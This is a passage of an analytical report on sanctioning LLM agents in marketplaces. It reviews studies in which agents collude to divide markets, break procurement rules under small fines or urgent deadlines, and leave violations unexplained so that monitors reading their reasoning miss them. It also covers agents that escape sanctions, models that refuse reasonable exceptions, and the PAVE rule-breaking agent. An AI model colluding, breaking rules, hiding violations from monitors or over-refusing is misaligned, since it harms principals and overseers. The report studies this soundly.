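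Each regime had 90 runs, 15 for each of six pairings of GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash:

| | No governance | Written prohibition | Sanctions and notices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean collusion tier | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Runs with strong or severe collusion | 71.1% | 68.9% | 24.4% |
| Runs with severe collusion | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |

The sanctions regime lowered the mean tier in all six pairings. The prohibition had no consistent effect. Under the prohibition, the mean tier fell from 3.20 to 2.40 with two copies of Grok-4 Fast but rose from 2.93 to 3.60 with two copies of GPT-5 Mini.

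The prospect of sanctions didn't prevent violations from the start. Across 90 runs, the program issued 303 warnings and 427 fines, nearly five fines per run, and 81 runs had at least one sanction. The researchers chose the schedule of fines in pilot runs, partly by discarding versions that failed to reduce severe collusion. They then collected fresh runs without changing the schedule, so the selection doesn't explain the improvement, but an operator shouldn't expect an untuned schedule to do as well.

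### The penalty and the notice

The institution changed a firm's chosen output only by suspending the firm, which happened just 12 times. The models must therefore have responded to something in their context, but the experiment can't show whether that was the loss of money.

Under the sanctions regime, every firm received a notice each round with its status, any fines, the other firm's status and advice on how to recover, beginning with "Diversify across commodities". A firm that followed this advice would lower its collusion score even if it didn't care about money. Firms under the written prohibition received no such advice. They were banned from specialising, but each was also asked to choose the quantities that maximised its own profit, and none was told whether its conduct so far counted as a violation.

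One published notice suggests how much a notice can differ from the penalties actually imposed. In round 25 of one run, a GPT-5 Mini firm received a notice that it was "PENALISED" at a rate of 100% of profits, although its most recent penalty dated from round 11.

Two more regimes would separate the effects, one with notices but no deductions and one with deductions but no notices. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues mention a pilot comparison that varied the salience of the fines, but give no results. The fall in total profit, from about 79,800 to 66,800 per run, doesn't separate the effects either, because the fines account for some of it.

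An operator that always sends both a fine and advice might not care which one works. But if a principal filters out the notices, its agent can learn about a fine only from lower profits. An agent that responds mainly to advice would keep dividing the market.

The program also sanctions firms for a pattern of output without establishing whether they agreed on it, so in a real marketplace it would penalise honest sellers that happen to serve only one region.

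### A fine on the company that the agent works for

In the duopoly, a fine reduces the profit that the model is told to maximise. In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026) studied a more ordinary arrangement, in which an assistant gives advice and its company would pay for any violation. Twelve models played a purchasing assistant in a company's chat system. An employee needed printer toner and asked which of five suppliers to use. A state regulation covered purchases above $1,000 and favoured suppliers certified under ISO 14001, an environmental management standard.

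The cheapest certified supplier charges $5,200 and the cheapest uncertified one $2,800, so complying costs an extra $2,400. It also means waiting five more days and accepting a supplier with slightly worse reviews. The assistant has standing instructions to be careful with money.

Some prompts mentioned a fine and described the chance of an audit in words. A company that cares only about money breaks even when the audit probability times the fine equals 2,400:

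| Fine | Chance of an audit, as the prompt puts it | Probability the researchers had in mind | Expected fine | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2,400 | "unlikely but possible" | 20% | $480 | 100% |
| $4,800 | "possible" | 50% | $2,400 | 50% |
| $7,200 | "likely" | 80% | $5,760 | 33% |

The small fine can never make compliance profitable, because it would only cancel the saving even if an audit were certain. The large fine makes compliance profitable if the company expects an audit at least one time in three.

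Okamoto and colleagues tested the three fines, and a version with no fine, with each of three wordings of the regulation. The first was a command to use certified suppliers, the second was a neutral statement that a regulation existed, and the third added that following it was not mandatory. They ran each of the twelve combinations 25 times per model. Overall compliance ranged from 43.5% to 89.5% across models, and neither benchmark scores nor developers' accounts of how they trained the models predicted which ones would comply.

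#### What happened when the prompt mentioned a fine

With a command and no fine, ten of the twelve models complied every time. Adding the small fine had very different effects:

| Model | Command, no fine | Command, small fine |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 100% | 100% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 100% | 100% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 100% | 88% |
| GLM 4.7 Flash | 83% | 62% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 100% | 48% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 34% |

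With the large fine, Gemini 3 Flash returned to 100% compliance. Okamoto and colleagues write that penalty information reduced compliance in all the models, but under a command, five of the twelve stayed at 100% with the small fine. The changes in several others were small enough to be chance, since a rate based on 25 trials has a margin of error of roughly ten points.

Cost explains part of Gemini's behaviour, since breaking the rule costs less than complying under the small fine and more under the large one. But breaking it looks cheaper still when no fine is mentioned, and Gemini never did so in that case. Mentioning a small fine apparently led Gemini to treat the rule as one more cost. Okamoto and colleagues compare this to Gneezy and Rustichini's study of day-care centres (2000), where more parents collected their children late after the centres introduced a fine for it.

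The size of the fine may not be the cause, though, because the prompts that mentioned a small fine also described an audit as unlikely, and those with a large fine described one as likely. Gemini could have been reacting to the low chance of an audit. Testing a small fine with a likely audit, and a large fine with an unlikely one, would separate the two effects.

When the prompt only reported that a regulation existed, the small fine reduced compliance more, from 93% to 40% for Kimi K2.5 and from 60% to 8% for Grok 4.1 Fast. This comparison is less controlled, because the version without a fine included a remark that the legal department wanted the assistant to be aware of the regulation, and the versions with a fine left it out.

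In a further test, stating a fine raised Grok 4.1 Fast's compliance most when the regulation was weakly worded. With a regulation that "recommends" certified suppliers instead of requiring them, the model complied in 8% of trials with no fine, 24% with the small fine, 88% with the medium one and 100% with the large one. With a regulation that "expects" certified suppliers, it complied in at least 92% of trials whatever the fine.

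#### News of other people's fines

Okamoto and colleagues also had the employee remark that another of the company's offices had just paid a $4,800 fine for a similar order. With the regulation stated neutrally and a small fine in force, this remark raised Grok's compliance from 8% to 92% and Gemini's from 12% to 80%. GLM 4.7 Flash, the least compliant model overall, improved by only 11 points, which could be due to chance. A remark that the other office had gone unpunished significantly lowered compliance in only two models, by 41 points in Nemotron 3 Super and 28 in Grok.

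This suggests that a marketplace could make each fine more effective by publishing it. However, the remark did more than report a fine. It gave an amount twice as large as the one in the prompt and ended by saying that the legal department wanted people to keep the case in mind.

Information about reputation strongly affected compliance even without a fine. When assistants were told that local groups were criticising companies that used uncertified suppliers, average compliance was 94%, compared with 69% for the neutrally worded regulation alone. Many assistants that had chosen an uncertified supplier also corrected themselves when simply asked to double-check their recommendation. Both results make it more plausible that the notices in the duopoly accounted for much of the effect.

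#### Instructions that outweigh the fine

A principal's instructions to its agent can cancel the effect of a fine. In one condition, a company's board set a policy that made cost the top priority, and it told departments not to let fines change a decision if the expected fine was below the cost of complying. Under this policy, Kimi, DeepSeek, Grok, Gemini and Gemma complied in at most 4% of trials, whatever the fine.

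With the large fine, this was a mistake even under the board's own policy. A "likely" audit made the expected fine far more than $2,400, so the certified supplier was the better choice on cost. The models seem to have put cost first without calculating the expected fine. A larger fine is unlikely to deter an agent that doesn't make this calculation. Every model also broke the rule when given an urgent deadline.

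#### Violations that the reasoning does not mention

The researchers classified the explanations that accompanied 6,743 violations. In 96% of them, the assistant mentioned the regulation, the audit or the fine, often while arguing that the saving was worth the risk. In the other 4%, it justified recommending an uncertified supplier only by price, quality or speed. A monitor that searched explanations for signs of a violation would miss these cases, but one that looked up the supplier's certification would catch them.

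The average combines conditions with very different results. When an employee pressed for an uncertified supplier, the assistant nearly always acknowledged the rule. In the basic trials, without that pressure, each model left between 7% and 27% of its violations unexplained. The 27% figure was for Qwen 3.5 Flash, one of the four most compliant models, so more compliant models were not necessarily easier to audit.

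### Agents that punish one another

Some researchers have let the agents impose sanctions themselves. They usually use the public goods game, in which each player divides its tokens between a private account and a shared pot. The pot grows before the players split it equally, so the group does best if everyone contributes, but each player does better by keeping its own tokens.

Teo (2026), in the working draft *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, used groups of four players who each received 20 tokens per round. Every token put in the pot returns 0.4 to each player, so a player loses 0.6 on each token contributed and gains 12 by keeping all 20. In one version, players can then punish each other. Each punishment point takes 1 token from the punisher and 3 from the target, so four points cancel the gain from contributing nothing.

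In the human experiments that Teo uses for comparison, a punishment stage raised contributions in the last round from about 3 tokens to 15. Teo's own groups consisted of copies of Qwen 2.5, in six sizes from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. The punishment stage lowered their contributions slightly at every size, by between 0.25 and 2.32 tokens.

The agents in this experiment may not have known that anyone could punish them, which weakens the conclusion that they ignore sanctions. The prompts in which Teo asks for a contribution explain the pot and list past contributions and earnings, but never mention punishment. If the version with punishment used the same prompts, the agents might have noticed that their earnings were lower than expected without knowing why.

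The punishments also often fell on the wrong players. At three of the six model sizes, agents that contributed more received more punishment, sometimes from the first round on. Only the largest model clearly tended to punish low contributors. Punishing those who obey a norm gives nobody a reason to obey it. Teo adds that the software recorded any answer it couldn't parse as a decision not to punish, so the actual amount of punishment may have been higher.

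In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) let agents choose whether to be subject to sanctions. Seven copies of a model played 15 rounds. In each round, every agent joined either a group whose members could reward and punish one another or a group without sanctions, and then decided how many of its 20 tokens to contribute. Agents could see everyone's actions from the last five rounds, including the sanctions.

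| Model | Choices of the group with sanctions | Mean contribution | Punishment per unit of reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 100% | 18.7 | 0.06 |
| GPT-4o | 98% | 13.7 | 0.00 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 59% | 14.9 | 0.50 |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 100% | 11.1 | 0.71 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 70% | 12.6 | 0.88 |
| o1-preview | 48% | 9.2 | 0.08 |
| o3-mini, low effort | 43% | 9.3 | 0.22 |
| o1-mini | 28% | 5.4 | 0.60 |

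The o1 and o3 models are reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues conclude that such models cooperate less, and the models' contributions support this. The claim that they avoid sanctions holds for only three of the five versions tested. At medium effort, o3-mini always chose the group with sanctions, and at high effort it did so more often than GPT-4o-mini, which isn't a reasoning model.

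High contributions in this game don't show that punishment deterred anyone. GPT-4o handed out essentially no punishment, whereas people in the original experiment punished more than they rewarded. o3-mini at high effort, which punished the most relative to rewarding, earned an average of 37 tokens per round, less than the 40 its agents would have earned if nobody had contributed or punished.

Avoiding a group with sanctions can be a response to them. An agent that contributes nothing does better in a group without sanctions, and o1-mini, which contributed the least, also chose that group most often. In an open system, a sanction may drive agents to a rival platform instead of changing how they behave. This helps the original platform but not the people who trade with those agents elsewhere.

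### Why the experiments disagree

*Law in Silico* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence against the idea that stating a penalty backfires. It had language models play 10,000 citizens with varied backgrounds, each with an opportunity to commit a crime such as shoplifting. The simulated crime rate fell steadily as the prompt described harsher punishment. When the prompt said that people rarely got into trouble, the rate rose well above its level with no such description. The models were imitating people, so this is weak evidence about agents that act for a principal. But the pattern resembles Gemini's, in that telling the model that enforcement was weak led to worse results than telling it nothing.

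The five set-ups differ in what the agent could read about the sanction and in who would bear it:

| Experiment | Who loses | What the agent can read about the sanction | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues | The firm it runs | Its status, its fines and how to recover, every round | Much less collusion |
| Okamoto and colleagues | The company it advises | The amount and the rough chance of an audit | Depends on the model, the wording and the fine |
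| Teo | The agent's own score | Perhaps only lower earnings | Slightly lower contributions |
| Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues | The agent's own score | The rules and recent sanctions | Choice of group varies by model |
| Wang and colleagues | The citizen it plays | How harsh the punishment is | Less crime as severity rises |

The design of the sanction seems to explain the sharpest contrast. In the duopoly, software sanctioned the firms that broke the rule and provided them with instructions on what to do differently. Teo's agents punished one another, often for contributing, and perhaps without explanation. The lack of deterrence there is what one would expect even from an agent that responds well to fines. Cartagena and Teixeira's finding that blocked tool calls didn't reduce attempts fits the same explanation, because their gate gave no advance notice.

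The effect of a written rule also depends on the task. A rule had almost no effect in the duopoly, but most models complied fully with one in the purchasing experiment. The purchasing rule concerned a single choice, and the list of suppliers showed which ones were certified. To obey the prohibition on market division, a firm had to recognise a pattern in its own output over many rounds while trying to earn as much as possible. The marketplace's norms differ in the same way, so a plain command might be enough for an agent that can see it is about to overbid but not for one that is gradually coming to divide the market.

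Models also differ within the same task, as Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-OSS-120B do under the small fine. The operator of an open system can't choose among them, so it has to set fines that deter the agents that calculate, and it has to state its rules clearly enough for the agents that respond to commands. A fine too small to deter is the worst option, because it may lead some agents to treat violations as merely an expense. Okamoto and colleagues suggest leaving the amounts of fines out of the prompts of models that react this way. A company can do that with its own assistant, but a marketplace that charges fines has to tell principals how large they are.

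Differences between models also limit how far these results extend to newer ones. The experiments used small or fast versions of commercial models, older reasoning models and models with public weights, not the strongest systems of late 2026. A more capable agent would probably calculate expected fines more accurately, so adequate fines would deter it more reliably and weak fines less reliably. It might also be better at spotting which violations go unnoticed. Teo cites a benchmark by Affonso (2026) in which larger models stopped cooperating in the last round of games with a known end, which the Qwen models did not do. If a marketplace announced the date of a seller's expulsion, it could expect an agent that plans ahead like this to stop cooperating before it left.

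### Training and the principal

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues propose training as the next step. A developer could use the institution's records as feedback to train a model to imitate the firms that complied, or to maximise profit after fines. They have not tested this. A model trained on fines could learn to avoid being fined without learning to follow the rules. If the marketplace catches one dishonest seller in four, three-quarters of the dishonest sales in the training data would go unpunished and look like successes. The fines would have to be large enough to outweigh the profit from those sales, as they would for an agent that calculates its expected profit.

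Sanctions that work through the principal may be the most dependable, because they require nothing of the agent. For example, suppose a company can choose between two assistants with the lowest and highest overall compliance rates in Okamoto and colleagues' experiment, 43.5% and 89.5% of orders. Over 100 orders, the first would commit 46 more violations than the second.

With a fine of $7,200 and an audit probability of 80%, each violation costs the company $3,360 on average, after subtracting the $2,400 it saves. Choosing the less compliant assistant therefore costs about $155,000 per 100 orders. With a fine of $2,400 and an audit probability of 20%, each violation earns the company $1,920 on average. The less compliant assistant is then worth about $88,000 more, which gives the company a reason to choose it.

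This calculation assumes that the company knows how often each assistant complies. Okamoto and colleagues found that published information about the models doesn't reveal this, so the company would have to test the assistants itself or learn from its fines, which would be slow if audits were rare. The operator could speed this up by telling each principal how often its agent attempts violations, including those a mediator blocks. A principal that wanted its agent to comply could then replace it before incurring many fines, and one that did nothing would find it harder to claim that a violation was an accident.

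## When breaking the rule is the better act

An agent is sometimes right to break a rule, but a principal that replaces it for doing so assumes it was wrong. King objects to regimentation because it makes no allowance for exceptional circumstances, such as an emergency in which a driver needs to speed. If the car's maker has limited it to 50 km/h, a driver with a dying passenger can go no faster, whereas under enforcement the driver can speed and explain afterwards.

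The argument applies to any norm written in advance for a whole class of cases. Suppose that after a storm, the marketplace forbids buyers to order more than ten generators a week because resellers are hoarding them. A hospital then loses its power supply and needs twelve. Its order breaks the norm without defeating its purpose, but the mediator refuses it because it exceeds the limit. Raising the limit for everyone would help the hospital, but resellers would then order twelve too.

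Grossi and colleagues argue that policy makers cannot foresee every circumstance. They also report a common assumption that regimentation makes a system more predictable but less flexible and less efficient, and note that researchers rarely study such assumptions formally. How much the lost flexibility matters depends on how valuable justified violations are and whether anyone can distinguish them from unjustified ones.

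### Exceptions written into the rule or granted by a person

The obvious reply is that an operator can regiment a norm and still allow exceptions. In the simplified notation used earlier, the marketplace could write:

norm generators: order exceeds 10 in a week and buyer is not a hospital → fail

This works if the operator foresees the exception and the mediator can check it against a reliable record, such as a register of hospitals. But the next week a water company may need fifteen generators to run its pumps, and a village cut off by the storm may want eleven. The operator can add a clause for each, but only after the first refusal has caused harm.

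A broader clause, "except in an emergency", would cover all three buyers, but the mediator has no record showing what counts as an emergency. If it takes the buyer's word, resellers will claim emergencies too, and the limit will stop only honest resellers.

A member of staff could judge each case instead, which would help the hospital if somebody answered within minutes. Human approval fails when the decision cannot wait, as with the speeding driver, or when the approver cannot verify the reason given. Approvers may also have a reason to be too strict. If they approve an order and the buyer resells the generators, the mistake is on record, but the marketplace may never learn what happened to a hospital they turned away.

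Another option is to let the agent override the block if it gives a reason, and to review the reason afterwards. This is enforcement with an extra step before the violation. An overridable warning reduced rule-breaking in Zhang and colleagues' airline tasks, but their counts don't separate justified overrides from mistaken ones.

### Technology that removes the choice to disobey

Legal scholars have a similar dispute about technology. In *Technological management and the rule of law*, Brownsword (2016) asks whether the rule of law can apply where technology, rather than rules, controls what people do. Technological management includes designs that make violations impossible or impractically difficult. A pilot can ignore a legal ban on flying drones near an airfield, but software that stops the drone at the boundary limits what the pilot can do without addressing what the pilot ought to do.

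Brownsword considers how the legal philosopher Lon Fuller's principles of legality might apply to designs that block violations. Fuller held, among other things, that laws should be public, clear and possible to obey. These principles fit awkwardly, because they mostly concern rules that people have to understand and follow. Laws need to be public because people can't be guided by rules they don't know about. Blocking works just as well in secret, so an operator that relies on it has less need to publish its rules. The agents' principals still need to know the rules in order to plan or object.

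Custers, a legal scholar at Leiden University, accepts that technology can enforce the law (which for him includes blocking violations) much more effectively than human officers can. But he warns that it can bypass legislators and courts and leave hardly any room for civil disobedience, which makes legal rules harder to challenge and can impede the development of legal systems. This could happen, for example, because courts often consider whether a law is unjust in cases where someone has broken it and is defending themselves, and those cases don't arise if nobody can break the law.

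The argument applies only partly to a marketplace. A seller who dislikes the rules can usually trade elsewhere, which a citizen can't easily do, and a refused buyer can complain without breaking anything. If the operator keeps a record of refusals and an independent party hears appeals, principals can still challenge a regimented norm. But an appeal may come too late for the hospital, and it offers little protection if the operator wrote the rule to favour itself and also decides the appeals. The case for leaving disobedience possible is therefore strongest for a dominant marketplace that sellers can't afford to leave.

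The legal argument is also about people, whereas an agent in an open system may have no view on whether a rule is just. The freedom to disobey matters mainly to the agent's principal. If the agent decides on its own which rules to break, the principal gains little from that freedom unless the agent's judgement is good.

### Whether agents choose the right exceptions

*When to Make Exceptions* (Kamal, 2022) introduced a set of questions to test whether language models could predict human judgements about cases in which breaking a rule may be morally permissible. A prompting method that led the model through steps based on theories of human moral reasoning beat seven existing models by 6.2% on F1, a measure of accuracy that penalises both missed cases and false positives. However, predicting a judgement is easier than acting on one, because nobody in the test was pressing the model for a particular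 answer.

Okamoto and colleagues applied that kind of pressure to their purchasing assistants. After listing the five suppliers, the employee added that the printer toner had to arrive fast and that the certified suppliers' delivery times of seven to eight days were too long. The employee gave no reason for the hurry and mentioned no harm from a delay.

The table gives compliance when the prompt stated the regulation neutrally and mentioned the small fine. The last column adds a standing instruction to follow all applicable laws "regardless of user request":

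| Model | No deadline | Urgent deadline | Urgent deadline, told to obey the law |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 96% | 9% | 45% |
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 84% | 0% | 100% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 80% | 8% | 4% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 68% | 0% | 16% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 64% | 0% | 0% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 50% | 0% | 35% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 40% | 0% | 39% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| GLM 4.7 Flash | 19% | 0% | 8% |
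| Gemini 3 Flash | 10% | 0% | 40% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 8% | 0% | 12% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Under the deadline, compliance fell to 9% or below in all twelve models, and Okamoto and colleagues call urgency a universal vulnerability. But the last few models hardly complied without a deadline either, so urgency can't explain much of their behaviour. Its effect is clearest in models such as GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen 3.5 Flash, which usually obeyed the regulation when there was no deadline. The small fine probably mattered too, since GPT-OSS-120B still complied in 58% of urgent trials when the prompt mentioned no fine.

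The measure also leaves out what may have been the best response, which was to tell the employee that no certified supplier would deliver in time and suggest asking the legal department. Okamoto and colleagues excluded trials in which the model named no supplier, so such a reply would not appear in the table. At least 15 of the 25 trials in every condition produced a recommendation, so it can't have been the usual response.

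Two other results suggest that the models weren't weighing the merits of an exception. When the employee claimed to be a department head and approved an exception to the certification requirement, Llama 4 Maverick and Nemotron 3 Super never complied with the requirement, although a department head has no obvious power to waive a state regulation. GPT-OSS-120B complied with it in 69% of those trials with the small fine. In a separate test without employee pressure, the researchers replaced the toner with safety equipment such as hard hats and fire extinguishers. Compliance changed by no more than 8 points in nearly every condition, and in no consistent direction.

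*Teaching AI to Handle Exceptions* (2025) found the opposite fault when it compared models from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI with 303 people in scenarios where following a policy to the letter could be harmful or impractical. The models refused exceptions significantly more often than the people in the vast majority of 60 sets of prompts. People refused less often when the exception departed less from the policy. Gemini models were the most flexible, and all the models allowed exceptions more often in the scenarios about traffic violations and customer service.

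The two studies used different models and tasks, so they don't contradict each other. Together they suggest that a language model may be too strict in one setting and too lax in another, depending on the wording of the rule and the request. The operator of an open system controls, at most, the wording of the rule. The operator has little reason to trust an opaque agent's choice of exceptions without being able to check the facts afterwards.

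Okamoto and colleagues recommend sending rushed requests to human reviewers. This works for a toner order, which can probably wait an hour, but it would delay requests that really are urgent.

### An agent built to break rules selectively

Yehia, Mohamed and colleagues (2026), in *PAVE*, try to build the judgement into the agent. They work with generative agents, which are language-model characters that imitate human behaviour in a simulated town. The name stands for the four modules that handle each decision:

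1. Perception records what is happening nearby, including hazards, their distance and severity, other agents' behaviour and any authority figure.
2. Assessment scores the situation from 1 to 100 on five counts: the risk of punishment, how far others are complying, how strongly others would expect compliance, the benefit of a violation, and its legitimacy.
3. Verdict decides whether to comply. If the legitimacy score is below the agent's personal threshold, the agent must comply, whatever the other scores are.
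4. Emulation carries out the decision, breaking only the rule in question, and lets nearby agents observe it.

The legitimacy score depends on three tests. Compliance must cause real harm, the violation must be the smallest one that would work, and no lawful action can achieve the same result. For example, an agent called Carlos Cooper has a threshold of 65. Before a fire starts in a café, he scores breaking a traffic rule at 8. When the fire is two tiles away on the map, the score rises to 91 and he flees the wrong way along a one-way street. Once he is far enough away, the score falls to 42 and he returns to the pavement.

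Yehia and colleagues ran each of three scenarios five times with each of four language models. In the first, eight agents escaped the café fire. With GPT-4o, they broke no rules before the fire, but once it started they chose to break the traffic rules in their way at 81% of opportunities, compared with 12% for ordinary generative agents. The second scenario added traffic officers who told agents to hold back. In the third, agents who were 15 minutes late for a meeting saw other people cross against a red light.

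The researchers also removed the threshold check, which they call the legitimacy gate, and left the other modules in place:

| Behaviour with GPT-4o | PAVE | PAVE without the gate | Ordinary generative agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broke unrelated rules during the fire | 2% | 21% | 31% |
| Obeyed the officer | 94% | 78% | 16% |
| Copied the jaywalkers | 4% | 39% | 58% |

The comparison with ordinary agents exaggerates the gate's contribution. Those agents rate the importance of events using a prompt that reserves high scores for events like a break-up or a college acceptance, so they gave the fire an average of 29 out of 100. PAVE agents, which received the fire's severity from the simulation as a number, gave it 87. Removing the gate is a fairer test, and doing so still made a large difference.

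However, the prompts had already answered the moral questions. They state that time pressure does not justify a violation, and they give a fire two tiles away as an example that deserves a score of 92. The experiment therefore shows that the models can apply exceptions described to them in advance, but not that they can handle unforeseen cases. Yehia and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test disputed emergencies or conflicting authorities.

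In the officer scenario, obedience also counts as a success even though the agents' own legitimacy scores exceeded their thresholds. The agents are right to wait if the officer can see a danger ahead, but if the officer is mistaken or an impostor, they are standing near a fire needlessly. Thirty human evaluators rated PAVE's decisions 5.78 out of 7 on average, compared with 3.42 for the ordinary agents, but they judged short excerpts and did not assess whether each exception was correct.

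In an open system, the principal would control the threshold. PAVE derives it from a description of the agent's character. A retired teacher who respects rules got a threshold of 75, and a fashion designer who trusts her own judgement got 40. A principal could describe its agent as reckless, and the operator would see neither the description nor the scores.

The three tests would be more useful to the operator when it reviews a violation. It could ask the hospital for evidence of the power failure, check that the hospital bought twelve generators and not forty, and find out whether another supplier could have delivered in time. A reseller would find it harder to pass these checks than to claim an emergency.

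### What each method costs

Suppose agents want to carry out 100 acts that break the letter of a norm. Twenty are justified and worth 500 each, and the other 80 cause harm H each. The figures in this comparison are invented.

If the operator blocks all 100 acts, it prevents the harm but loses the justified ones, at a cost of 20 × 500 = 10,000. Under enforcement, it excuses the 20 justified acts and deters three-quarters of the harmful ones, so 20 harmful acts remain. Monitoring costs 2,000. Fines only move money between parties, so they don't count as a cost. The total is

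2,000 + 20H

The two methods cost the same when H is 400. Below that, enforcement is cheaper, and above it, blocking is. More generally, the break-even harm is 8,000 divided by the number of harmful acts that still happen:

| Share of harmful acts deterred | Harmful acts that still happen | Break-even H |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 8 | 1,000 |
| 75% | 20 | 400 |
| 50% | 40 | 200 |
| None | 80 | 100 |

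If the agents ignore sanctions altogether, enforcement can still be the better method for minor harms, because blocking would sacrifice the justified acts.

Missed detections reduce deterrence. Suppose the fine is 1,000 and the monitor catches 30% of violations, so the expected fine is 300. If 60 of the 80 harmful acts would gain the agent no more than 300, the fine deters three-quarters of them. If detection drops to 20%, the expected fine drops to 200. If only 40 of the acts would gain the agent no more than 200, the fine then deters half of them, and the break-even harm falls from 400 to 200.

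Whether the operator can undo the harm matters as well. The calculation so far treats all harm as permanent. If the operator could fully reverse every harmful act that it detected, only the undetected ones would count:

| | Monitor catches 30% | Monitor catches 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Detected harm is reversible | 571 | 250 |
| Harm is irreversible | 400 | 200 |

With these figures, the drop in detection matters more than reversibility, because an operator can't undo what it hasn't noticed. But irreversible harms, such as leaked patient records, also tend to be large, so they may exceed all of these break-even points.

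An operator who looks only at the average harm observed so far can miss this danger. Suppose 79 of the 80 harmful acts would each do 100 units of harm and one would do 100,000. The average across all 80 is about 1,350, so blocking is clearly better. But if 20 of the 80 happen at random, there is a 75% chance that they don't include the disastrous one. The operator would then see only harms of 100 and conclude that enforcement was working well.

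Mistakes about which acts are justified also strengthen the case for blocking. If agents expected the operator to punish 5 of the 20 justified acts, they might not carry those out, a loss of 2,500. The break-even harm would then fall from 400 to 275. False excuses have a similar effect, because an agent that can pass off a harmful act as an emergency is less deterred by the fine.

The operator could also block the acts and have a person review requests for exceptions. Suppose each of the 100 requests costs 30 to review, the reviewers approve 15 of the 20 justified acts in time, and they wrongly approve 4 of the 80 harmful ones. The cost is then

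3,000 + 5 × 500 + 4H = 5,500 + 4H

Review costs less than the original version of enforcement when H is above about 219, and less than blocking everything until H reaches 1,125. This advantage depends on how quickly the reviewers act. If they approved only 5 of the justified acts in time, review would cost at least 3,000 + 15 × 500 = 10,500, more than refusing every request automatically.
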